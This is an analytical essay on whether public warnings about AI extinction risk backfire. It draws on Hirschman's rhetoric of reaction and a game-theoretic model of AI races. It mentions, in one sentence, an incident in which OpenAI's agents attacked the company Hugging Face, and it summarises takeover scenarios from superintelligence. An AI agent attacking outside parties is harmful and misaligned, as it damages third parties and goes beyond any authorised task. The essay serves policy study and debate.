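# Do public warnings about AI risk backfire? Effects on complacency, competition and attention

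## What AI risk warnings are and how they are said to backfire

An AI risk warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may cause severe harm, up to human extinction. Its purpose is to change what people or institutions do. An extinction warning is an AI risk warning about human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Philosophers, campaigners, company leaders and departing employees have issued AI risk warnings for more than a decade, mostly hoping to make the people who build, fund and regulate AI more careful. Critics say the warnings can backfire. Some of them work on AI safety and accept that the danger is real, but doubt that public warnings help.

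Because the definition depends on purpose, some cases are borderline. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report included a section on how people might misuse the model to make bombs or mix dangerous chemicals, according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. Such a disclosure counts as a warning only if the company wants readers to act on it, and outsiders often disagree about whether the company wants that.

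Most of the argument about backfire concerns a handful of warnings:

- In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a machine intelligence well above the human level would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals.
- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that went on to collect 31,810 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
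- In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller whose title is a fair summary of its thesis about superintelligence.
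- In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", and a wave of further warnings followed.

The pause letter of 2023 is easier to judge than the extinction statement of the same year because it asked for a specific act, and anyone can check whether the laboratories paused. The extinction statement asked for nothing in particular. Its publishers said they wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts take the severe risks seriously. By that standard, the statement succeeded as soon as people began to discuss it, whatever they did next. But Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also wanted it to prompt thought about policies that would reduce the risk.

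### Who issues the warnings

Bostrom wrote as an academic with no AI product to sell. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the risk. Campaigners include the two organisations behind the 2023 documents, as well as Yudkowsky and Soares, who for years treated public persuasion as a distraction before taking it up themselves.

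Company leaders warn about AI while continuing to build it. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies, including his own, to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He has since published a second essay on the same theme, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Finally, staff issue warnings, either as they leave or while still employed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing development.

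Listeners take the speaker's position into account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that many people took his post for a blunder or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Coxon had expected such suspicion. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and told a reporter that he had left before any of his shares vested.

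### Three ways to backfire

Critics make three claims, and they often run them together.

A complacency effect occurs when a warning leaves its audience less concerned, or less ready to act, than it would have been without the warning.

An acceleration effect occurs when a warning leads developers, investors or governments to build AI faster, or with less care, than they otherwise would have. For example, a developer who hears that advanced AI will be immensely powerful, and that careless people may build it, may decide that careful people had better build it first, and speed up. His rivals, who think of themselves as the careful ones, then speed up too. *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, in Outlook Business, quotes Coxon describing this thinking at Anthropic, where he says people understand the stakes well but "believe no one else will act responsibly". He also objected to using fear of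 OpenAI and China as a reason to move faster.

Coxon's testimony is good evidence that the reasoning exists, but weaker evidence for the rest of the claim. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, though he worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. An employee's fear of rivals also need not come from public warnings, since the people who build the technology can work out for themselves that it is powerful.

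A displacement effect occurs when a warning about one AI harm lowers concern, coverage or policy effort for another. Meyer argued that the extinction statement drew attention to possible long-term risks and away from propaganda and bias. The linguist Emily Bender put it more bluntly at the time, telling people to worry about what corporations were doing and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. An essay in the science magazine Undark added a motive, arguing that AI companies benefit when the public fixates on speculative threats because present harms cost money to fix. Lennard (2026) repeated the criticism during the latest wave of warnings, and said in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that data centres and military AI were being neglected.

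Campaigns about other AI issues could also displace attention from extinction, though critics of extinction warnings seldom mention this. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a long-standing worry among safety advocates that campaigns about jobs, child safety or data centres would push extinction out of legislation altogether. The commentator Anton Leicht still holds that view. Of the three claims, displacement is the one that researchers have tested most directly on the public. In an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, people who saw apocalyptic messages about AI stayed alert to its present harms, according to the University of Zurich's announcement. This is evidence against displacement in individual readers, but it leaves open whether extinction warnings take newspaper space and committee time away from present harms.

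### Four kinds of complacency

"Complacency" covers at least four different reactions, and they call for different remedies.

Disbelief means that people reject the warning. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places AI at the end of a list of predicted catastrophes, including nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, none of which has destroyed civilisation, though it accepts that each prediction needs to be assessed on its merits. People also reject warnings when they suspect the motives behind them, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. Disbelief alone is not a complacency effect, because someone who dismisses a warning may be no more complacent than before. The warning does harm only if it makes people more dismissive, for instance by making them distrust the next one.

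Fatigue means that people once took the matter seriously and have tired of it. Amodei described something close to this in a January 2026 essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). He wrote that AI "doomerism" peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that attention then shifted to opportunity, even though the real danger had drawn nearer. He blamed fashion and the quasi-religious tone of some warnings. It is unclear from his account whether repetition wore people out or useful products simply gave them something else to talk about.

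Fatalism means believing a warning but seeing no point in acting on it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. These figures are consistent with fatalism, but also with people rarely thinking about extinction until a pollster raises it. Fatalists are distinguished by low efficacy, meaning they doubt that a recommended action works or that they can carry it out. John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, told Transformer that the task was less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than "that they can make a difference".

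False reassurance is nearly the opposite state of mind, in which people hear the warning and conclude that the responsible parties have the problem under control. The extinction statement could have this effect because the heads of the largest AI companies signed it, and a reader could easily take their signatures for a promise to act. As Meyer pointed out, the statement committed them to no action that might limit their options. Meyer did not claim that anyone had misread it this way, and the example remains conjecture.

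A campaigner who counters one of these reactions may strengthen another. For example, news of what companies and governments are already doing may motivate a fatalist but make a reassured reader complacent again.

A weaker complaint, which people often confuse with complacency, is that the warnings fail to motivate lasting action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) state in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation, and they list psychological barriers such as the avoidance of thoughts about death. This is a claim of futility, to use the economist Albert Hirschman's word. Even if it is correct, it does not mean that the warnings made people less willing to act.

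### Four audiences

A warning that AI could cause human extinction also implies that AI could be extremely powerful. Whether the danger or the power matters more depends on who hears the warning.

The general public mostly takes warnings about AI to mean that it is dangerous. Axios compared a lab researcher's 10% risk estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Developers, meaning AI companies and the people who work in them, may also take the warnings to mean that AI is powerful. The standard example is Bostrom's book, which brought the fear of superintelligence to the bestseller list and, according to Transformer, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. In earlier years, safety advocates had kept quiet for fear that warnings would encourage people to build the technology.

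Investors and customers form a third audience, and commentators disagree about how the warnings affect them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's power. Fast Company says that company leaders are damaging their own brand, citing a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% of respondents said that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. Both could be right if investors and customers react differently, which is one reason to measure a company's share price and its popularity separately.

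Governments were also divided. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered Amodei's essay by refusing a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that a Chinese reply dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's essay gave both sides material to use, since it argued for slowing down but also promised that the United States need not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Trump refused to slow down, but his remark does not show that the essay led him to speed up or otherwise change course.

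### Compared with what?

Every definition above involves a comparison with what would have happened without the warning. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so the usual substitute is to compare the world before a warning with the world after it, which can be very misleading.

Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that the world was in peril, reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had meanwhile turned against data centres. By September 2026, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which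 a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. On either explanation, much of the alarm that followed Coxon's post had sources other than its argument, and some of the anger about electricity bills would be wrongly counted as an effect of the post in a before-and-after comparison.

The same problem applies to what companies do. Amodei published his essay days after Coxon resigned, but the reasons he gave were the growing role of AI in building its successors and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. A chief executive's stated reasons may be incomplete, but he might well have published much the same essay if Coxon had stayed in his job.

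Proving that a warning caused some harm does not show that the warning was a mistake. A side effect is a single consequence that the speaker did not intend. The net effect is the sum of all the consequences, good and bad, compared with what would have happened without the warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if nobody speaks up. A warning prompts a new company to join the race, which adds one percentage point, and prompts a government to require safety tests, which removes three. The chance falls to 8%, so the warning did more good than harm even though it accelerated the race. If the tests remove only half a point, the chance rises to 10.5% and the warning backfired overall. The new company adds the same risk in both cases, so documenting that side effect alone does not show whether the warning backfired overall.

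Political violence illustrates the difficulty. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that apocalyptic language may be worsening a trend of such attacks. Transformer counters that decades of climate activism, also conducted in existential terms, have not produced the violence one would expect if such language reliably radicalised people. If Abrams is right, the warnings have a serious side effect that none of the three definitions covers. Judging their net effect would also require knowing what they achieved. Even Noema's sceptical essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* grants that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention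 to safety.

A warning may turn some readers into fatalists while making the public as a whole more concerned. It would have a complacency effect on the public only if overall concern fell.

| Effect | Audience | What one would have to measure | Kind of evidence that exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complacency | General public | Concern and readiness to act among people who met the warning and similar people who did not | Message experiments, polls, research on other hazards |
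| Acceleration | Developers | Pace of development and care over safety, with and without the warning | Formal models, company histories, insiders' accounts |
| Acceleration | Investors and customers | Investment and purchases that would not have happened without the warning | Mostly commentary, some polls |
| Acceleration | Governments | Spending, rules and treaties, with and without the warning | Official statements, case histories |
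| Displacement | General public and governments | Concern, coverage and policy effort for the other harm | Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, polls, media counts |

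## The perversity, futility and jeopardy arguments applied to AI warnings

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of claims that well-meant actions backfire, mostly claims about revolutions, voting rights and help for the poor. He sorted them into three types. A perversity argument is the claim that an action produces the opposite of what it aims at, a futility argument that it changes nothing that matters, and a jeopardy argument that it endangers something valuable already achieved. Critics of AI warnings make a perversity argument when they allege a complacency or acceleration effect, and a jeopardy argument when they allege a displacement effect.

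### Hirschman's examples and his suspicion of perversity

In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture based on a chapter of his then-unfinished book, Hirschman (1988) traced the perversity argument from Edmund Burke's attack on the French Revolution to the American welfare debates of the 1980s. One of his examples was England's Poor Laws, which from 1795 topped up low wages, especially on farms. Critics said this encouraged idleness and so created the poverty it was meant to relieve. In 1834 Parliament agreed and made the workhouse the only form of relief, with conditions bad enough to deter anyone who had another choice. Riots followed, and Dickens attacked the workhouses in *Oliver Twist*. The perversity argument then lost its respectability until American critics of welfare revived it in the 1970s and 1980s.

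In *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, the political theorist Dunn (1991) picks out Hirschman's examples of the other two arguments, futility and jeopardy. Italian social scientists of the late nineteenth century argued that democracy was futile because new political institutions never change who is really subordinate to whom. Opponents of wider voting rights in nineteenth-century Britain used a jeopardy argument, that democracy would endanger personal liberty and especially private property. Dunn also thinks Hirschman misclassified Burke's argument as perversity when it was jeopardy. In Dunn's reading, Burke mainly feared that rebuilding the French state on democratic lines would destroy rights people already had.

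Hirschman argued that opponents of reform constantly appeal to perversity, and that it happens much less often than they say. He suspected that people like the argument because it flatters them, letting them feel that they foresee consequences ordinary reformers miss. He also saw perverse effects as only one extreme in a wide range of possible side effects. Some unintended consequences are welcome, and some policies have hardly any. He thought side effects commonly cancel only part of a policy's benefit. Drivers who wear seatbelts may relax and cause a few accidents, but he considered it very unlikely that compulsory seatbelts would increase the total number of fatal accidents.

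Hirschman had checked one perversity claim himself. Most local accounts of a 1936 Colombian land reform held that it had ruined the tenants it was meant to help, because landowners evicted them before they could become owners. After examining the historical record, Hirschman concluded that the law had produced various useful results and that people had been misled by repeating the story automatically.

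Still, he accepted that perverse effects occasionally occur. He expected few of them mainly because governments make policy in small, repeated steps, so they have a good chance of noticing when a measure is doing the opposite of what they want.

### What changes when the action is a warning

Hirschman wrote about reforms, and a warning is speech. Some of his reasons for optimism carry over badly.

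A seatbelt restrains the driver whatever he thinks of it, so it has a mechanical benefit to set against any side effects. A warning works only through how people interpret it, and if every listener draws the wrong conclusion, it has no benefit at all. The side effects of a warning are also harder to correct. A government that finds its benefit rules discouraging work can change the rules, but an author whose book has inspired somebody to start an AI company can't undo that by withdrawing the book. He also has no regular statistic, like the number of road deaths, that he could use to detect the problem.

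A reform usually has a stated aim to judge it by. When a warning is as vague as the 2023 extinction statement, people can disagree about what the opposite of its aim would be.

The critics also differ from the ones Hirschman described, who endorsed a popular goal, sincerely or not, because attacking it openly would have lost them support. Many people who worry that AI warnings backfire think AI may kill them. This removes one reason to suspect their motives, though it isn't evidence that they are right.

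The sociologist Robert Merton is a better guide to the effects of speech. His 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action covered ordinary causes such as ignorance, error and caring so much about immediate results that people ignore later ones. He added that, only in human affairs, a public prediction becomes part of the situation it is about and can change the outcome. His example was a self-defeating prophecy, Marx's forecast that workers under capitalism would grow steadily poorer. Socialists spread the forecast, workers organised, and their unions slowed the process Marx had described.

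An extinction warning is meant to be a self-defeating prophecy, in which people believe the warning and act to prevent what it predicts. A successful warning and a false alarm therefore look much the same afterwards, because humanity survives in both cases.

The acceleration effect is closer to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* introduces the idea with W. I. Thomas's maxim, "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Likewise, a developer's belief that rivals will race recklessly can help make them do so. The self-fulfilling prediction here is about how competitors will behave. People can make that prediction without warning about extinction, and vice versa, which is one reason to be careful about blaming extinction warnings for the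 race.

### The perversity argument

Schmied (2026) has collected the ways in which AI safety could do harm. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), he includes the possibility that raising awareness speeds up AI progress, and notes that safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some supporters of a pause have worked the worry out in more detail on the forums where safety advocates discuss strategy. They don't think the early warnings did net harm, since the same warnings created the field of research on making AI safe. They are more worried about campaigns aimed at politicians, who work under adversarial pressures and control far more resources than a start-up does. Put as premises, the argument is roughly this:

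1. A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that AI could be extremely powerful.
2. Some people with the money or authority to build AI take this in for the first time, and decide to build it or to build it faster.
3. Their extra effort outweighs any caution that the warning produces in other people.
4. Faster development makes a catastrophe more likely.
5. So the warning makes more likely the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

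The first premise is hard to deny as it stands, but power that nobody controls is no use to whoever builds it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this point in its title, since "everyone" includes the builder. A reader who finishes the book and decides to build superintelligence has accepted only half of its message. People do read warnings this selectively, especially when they think they are more careful than their competitors, but a warning can be worded to make this harder.

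The second premise was much more plausible in 2014 than it is now. Some campaigners reply that it is too late to worry about drawing attention to AI, because the leading companies already have the money and the talent. Their critics answer that some ministers, generals and investors have still barely thought about advanced AI, and that a campaign may prompt them to start.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is speculation, and people who use the argument rarely offer evidence for it. Heads of government who come to believe that AI is dangerous might compete, or they might negotiate a treaty. A new government project could conceivably even slow everyone down by dividing scarce researchers and chips among more teams, though this is also speculation.

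If a warning speeds up AI development, its effect on risk depends on which developers speed up and what work they skip. The same warning could make a developer hurry and also test its models more thoroughly. Judging the risk by speed alone would then give the wrong answer.

Schmied also mentions two ways that safety efforts could backfire without involving a race. Activists can polarise people against their cause, and misleading or insufficiently useful safety work can give a false sense of security. Warnings could clearly have the first effect. The second mainly concerns safety work itself, such as a company's tests, and would apply to a warning only if it gave false reassurance. Most of the other items on his list have nothing to do with public warnings. One is that people in control of a very powerful AI might do worse things with it than the AI would have done alone. Evidence that safety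 research has made AI more capable is therefore not evidence about the effect of open letters.

A similar confusion arises over China, between the effects of warnings and the effects of a pause. Pausing AI could hand the lead to China even if no warning had ever changed anybody's behaviour, so that claim doesn't show that warnings speed up the race. Someone can oppose a unilateral American pause and still want more warnings, in the hope that they lead to a treaty or to mandatory testing. It is also possible to favour a pause and think that frightening politicians in public is a bad way to get one. An official who rejects a slowdown by mentioning China is objecting to the policy, and his objection isn't enough to show that the warning made him go faster.

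### The futility argument

The futility argument is shorter:

1. Commercial and military competition sets the pace of AI development.
2. Public warnings don't change what the competitors stand to gain or lose.
3. So AI development continues at the same pace whatever anyone says.

Supporters of the futility argument can point to the open letter of 2023, after which the laboratories did not pause, and to the atomic scientists who campaigned after 1945 but failed to prevent a nuclear arms race. Both cases provide some evidence, but the second is a single example, and the arms race may still have been slower or less deadly than it would have been without the campaign.

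Competition matters a great deal, but the first premise leaves out the law, the willingness of engineers to do the work, and the consent of the towns where companies want to build data centres. These all affect the pace, and they all depend partly on public opinion. The second premise is weaker still, because governments can change what competitors stand to lose by imposing liability or licensing, and they are more likely to do so if voters ask for it. In Merton's example, Marx's followers also believed they had found a law that no one could alter, and publicising it helped to alter it.

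Even if the futility argument is correct, it is only about the pace of development. A warning that doesn't change the pace might still lead a company to test its models better, or a government to prepare for accidents. Futility is also a poor reason for keeping quiet, because useless warnings mainly waste the time of the people who issue them. Dunn remarks that telling people an attractive action will have no important consequences deters them much less than telling them the consequences will be disagreeable.

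### The jeopardy argument

There are two versions of the jeopardy argument, which differ in what the warnings are supposed to endanger. The first is about work on present harms, and the objections of Meyer, Bender and Lennard to extinction warnings can be put in this form:

1. People working on present harms such as bias and propaganda have won some attention, money and rules.
2. Journalists and legislators have a limited amount of time for AI.
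3. Extinction warnings use up time that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. What is lost in this way is worth more than what the warnings achieve.
5. So the warnings do more harm than good.

Critics could object to the first premise by saying that the gains were small, although supporters can answer that small gains are the easiest to lose. The second premise is that attention to AI is fixed. That may be nearly true of a parliamentary committee on a particular afternoon, but over several years a frightening warning could increase the total, and some of the people it draws in might take an interest in bias. On the third premise, Hoes and Gilardi's experiment found that individual readers stayed alert to present harms, and a newspaper story about extinction may have displaced one that had nothing to do with AI. The fourth premise requires weighing a small chance of a very large loss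 against smaller losses that are happening now. Hirschman thought that arguments of this kind persuade fewer people than perversity arguments do, because the harms and benefits are so different that weighing them is bound to be subjective.

The same argument can also be made about competing catastrophic risks. A commenter on Schmied's list suggested that the focus on AI could lead people to neglect other threats to humanity, including some that turn out to be more pressing. Schmied doubted that this was a major worry.

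The second version of the argument is about the warners' own credibility:

1. People who warn about AI have some public trust, which they will need again.
2. The public hears an extinction warning as a prediction.
3. The years pass and there is no extinction.
4. So the public trusts the next warning less, including one that is correct.

Here the first premise is doubtful for company leaders, whom many people already suspect of marketing. The second depends on how the warning is worded. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade leaves a chance of nearly 90% that nothing of the sort happens, so survival would hardly refute it, though a newspaper could easily report in 2036 that it had been refuted. The third is true of every successful warning, for the reason Merton gave, and it does damage only if people blame the warners for having been wrong. Schmied left crying wolf off his main list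 because, in his view, many safety advocates are no longer so openly or confidently pessimistic and so have less credibility to lose. That seems right about those advocates, but less so about Yudkowsky and Soares, who titled their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Whether trust falls after a false alarm is an empirical question, and there is evidence on it from other hazards.

### When perversity and futility conflict

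A critic who says that a warning made the leading laboratories speed up cannot also say that they would have gone just as fast without it. Hirschman observed that the perversity and futility arguments are so hard to combine that they usually come from different critics. The contradiction is easier to miss in a loose discussion of AI, because "it only makes things worse" and "nobody will stop anyway" both sound like reasons to stay quiet.

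The perversity and futility arguments can both be true if they are about different people. Suppose that three companies already hire every researcher and buy every chip they can. A warning won't make them go any faster, so the futility argument holds for them. If the same warning persuades a finance ministry to fund a fourth project, the perversity argument holds for the ministry. The arguments can also both be true if they are about different outcomes or dates. A warning might leave the pace of development unchanged but turn some of the public into fatalists. Similarly, a warning in 2014 might bring new people into the field, while one in 2026 might add nothing to the motivation the industry already has.

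Campaigners make a futility argument of their own when they say that further warnings can't do harm because the companies are already racing. The argument is reasonable, since companies already moving at full speed can't go any faster, but it doesn't show that warnings would slow them down or do any other good.

### Arguments on the other side

Dunn reports that Hirschman's attitude changed as he worked on the book. He had set out to deflate conservative arguments, and ended up writing a chapter about the equally mechanical arguments of progressives. Hirschman summarised these in an article for The American Prospect, where he advised reformers to use them sparingly:

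- We are in, or about to be in, a desperate predicament, so we must act immediately whatever the consequences. This is the imminent-danger argument, and Hirschman set it against perversity.
- History is moving our way, so resistance is pointless. This is the counterpart of futility.
- The new reform will strengthen the old ones. This is the counterpart of jeopardy.

AI warnings rely heavily on the first. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an especially clear example, and Coxon's resignation post is similar. The extinction statement is milder, because ranking a danger with pandemics and nuclear war leaves room to ask about the drawbacks of a particular response.

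In Hirschman's version, the phrase "whatever the consequences" is meant to neutralise the perversity objection in advance, because no side effect can matter if everyone is going to die anyway. Some pause campaigners argue this way when they say that the race between companies is already enough to end the world, so governments joining it would be a small additional worry. But that follows only if catastrophe is certain and its date is fixed. If there is any chance of solving the problem in time, a faster race reduces that chance.

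In The American Prospect, Hirschman called the imminent-danger argument a kind of blackmail and the easiest of the three to give up. He agreed with the economist Gunnar Myrdal that reformers should defend their policies as right and just, without invoking imaginary disasters. This advice works well for redistribution, which has a moral case whether or not a revolution is coming. It works less well for AI, since hardly anyone would want to stop training large models if they were harmless. Part of it still applies, though, because Coxon's complaint that companies are gambling with other people's lives is a moral objection as well as a forecast. The moral objection doesn't depend on a high probability of extinction, because the rest of us never agreed to take the risk.

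The conservative magazine Chronicles replied in its review of the book that the imminent-danger argument is sometimes true. It gave the example of Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and died in exile on Taiwan.

The other two progressive arguments also appear in the AI debate, in unexpected places. A developer who says that somebody will build superintelligence anyway is arguing both that history is moving that way and that warnings are futile. Campaigners use the mutual-support argument when they hope that rules on child safety or jobs will also help prevent extinction. Hirschman advised looking for conflicts between two such goals before an opponent finds them, and Leicht's fear that popular causes will crowd extinction risk out of legislation is a good place to start.

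### Does naming the argument refute it?

Lozada (2022) remarks in *A good faith examination of bad faith* that readers who learn Hirschman's categories start to see them everywhere. Naming an argument's category does not refute it, but these readers may be tempted to dismiss "your warning will speed up the race" as "just the perversity argument".

Several of Hirschman's critics thought that he encouraged the habit. Raymond Boudon, a French sociologist whose survey of perverse effects Hirschman had cited, answered the book in 1992 with an essay whose title questions whether rhetoric is reactionary. Hirschman replied in the same issue of the French journal and drew on that reply in *The Rhetoric of Reaction — Two Years Later* (1993). Jerry Muller's review accused Hirschman of a "rhetoric of recrimination". The libertarian Mises Review complained that he was temperamentally unable to directly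 address an argument such as Mises and Hayek's case against socialist planning.

Dunn, a much friendlier reader, stated the principle behind the complaint, which is that rebutting an argument requires showing either that its reasoning is faulty or that it doesn't apply to the case in hand. Hirschman's lecture did neither for the welfare debates, and he said he was not trying to. People may also keep making an argument because it keeps turning out to be right, so its repetition doesn't show that it is false.

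If most perversity claims of the past two centuries had proved wrong, that would be a reason to start out sceptical about a new one. Hirschman leaned towards that view, but he chose his examples and didn't count successes and failures, so his work gives only an impression of how often such claims are wrong. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) examined newer disputes, including those over "nudges", which are small changes in how governments or firms present a choice. It concluded that evidence sometimes supports the three objections, but that they are often speculation without evidence. It is therefore reasonable to ask critics of AI warnings for their evidence, but not to dismiss their objections without considering it.

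Believing false perversity claims also does harm. Parliament acted on one in 1834, and during the years when safety advocates kept quiet, they were acting on a perversity claim that may have been true or false. In The American Prospect, Hirschman described a memorandum on American proposals to deduct child support from absent fathers' wages. It listed every bad reaction its author could think of, from working off the books to disappearing and taking a new identity. Hirschman found the exercise useful, but pointed out that being able to imagine a reaction reveals very little about how many people will have it. The same applies to lists of the ways AI safety might do harm.

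### Three tests for a backfire claim

A claim that an AI warning backfired has to pass three tests.

A warning backfired only if it caused the response. Trump refused a slowdown after Amodei's essay, but the timing alone doesn't show that the essay caused the refusal. A founder's statement that a book led him to start an AI company is better evidence, although cheap computing power and eager investors might have led him to start one anyway.

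A critic who says a warning backfired has to show that the response ran against the warning's aim, which means saying what the aim was. If it was to lower the risk of extinction, a new company founded by people who took the warning seriously could be a success if it makes the whole field more careful, or a failure if it only makes the field more crowded. For a displacement claim, the critic has to show instead that some other good suffered.

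**The response outweighed the intended effects.** Hirschman's seatbelt example passes the first two tests but fails this one, because some drivers do relax and some of them crash, yet fewer people die overall. Showing that a warning passes requires an estimate of its net effect, and for AI warnings such estimates are little more than guesses. After listing the harms, Schmied put the chance that AI safety efforts have done more good than harm so far at about 60%, and added that he would change the figure easily. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as putting the odds for such work barely above even. Both estimates cover AI safety as a whole, and neither man gave a separate figure for public warnings.

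## Models of how a warning could speed up or slow down a race

The main premise of the perversity argument is that the extra effort a warning provokes outweighs the caution it produces. Game theorists can examine this premise without knowing any history, by writing down what each competitor wants and believes and working out what it would do. They can show that a warning could speed up a race, and under what conditions, but not that any warning did.

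### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their race works like this:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
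4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. µ determines how much skill matters. If µ is large, cutting corners on safety helps a team very little, and if it is small, almost any team can win by cutting enough of them.

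Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. They did this for three situations, which differ in what the teams know about capabilities. Their formulas give these results for two teams with µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
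| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

When e = 1 and neither team knows any capabilities, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now faces a one-point risk of disaster, which lowers its chance of winning safely by half a point. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety, and both stay at total safety.

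A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3 and its safety level averages 2/3, so the chance of disaster is one in three.

When both capabilities are known, the leader's choice of safety level depends on how close its rival is. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.2. That gives the rival almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to the leader's victory because at e = 1 that victory is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, so that the rival couldn't win even by taking no precautions. The leader's safety level is lower in closer races, and the chance of disaster averages 42% over all possible gaps.

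In this model, more information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Ignorance is always safest, but knowing everybody's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if µ and e are both low.

The teams in this model learn about capability, and they already know exactly how dangerous it is to skimp on safety. The result is a reason to worry when a company announces how close it is to a breakthrough, but it doesn't bear directly on warnings that AI could kill people.

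### What a warning could change

A warning can do little to change µ, which depends mostly on the technology. It could more plausibly change the number of teams or the enmity between them.

When e = 1 and no team knows any team's capability, adding a third team to the example raises the chance of disaster from zero to one in three. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high.

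A warning could raise or lower enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival as a fraction of how much it minds a disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team values winning at 10, a rival's success at 4 and a disaster at 0. Losing to the rival is 6 worse than winning and a disaster is 10 worse, so enmity is 0.6. If a warning persuades the team that a disaster would be worse than it thought, say −10, the gap between winning and a disaster grows to 20. Enmity falls to 0.3, and the team takes more care. If the warning instead persuades the team that winning is worth 20, with a disaster still at 0, losing is 16 worse than winning and a disaster is 20 worse. Enmity then rises to 0.8, and the team takes less care.

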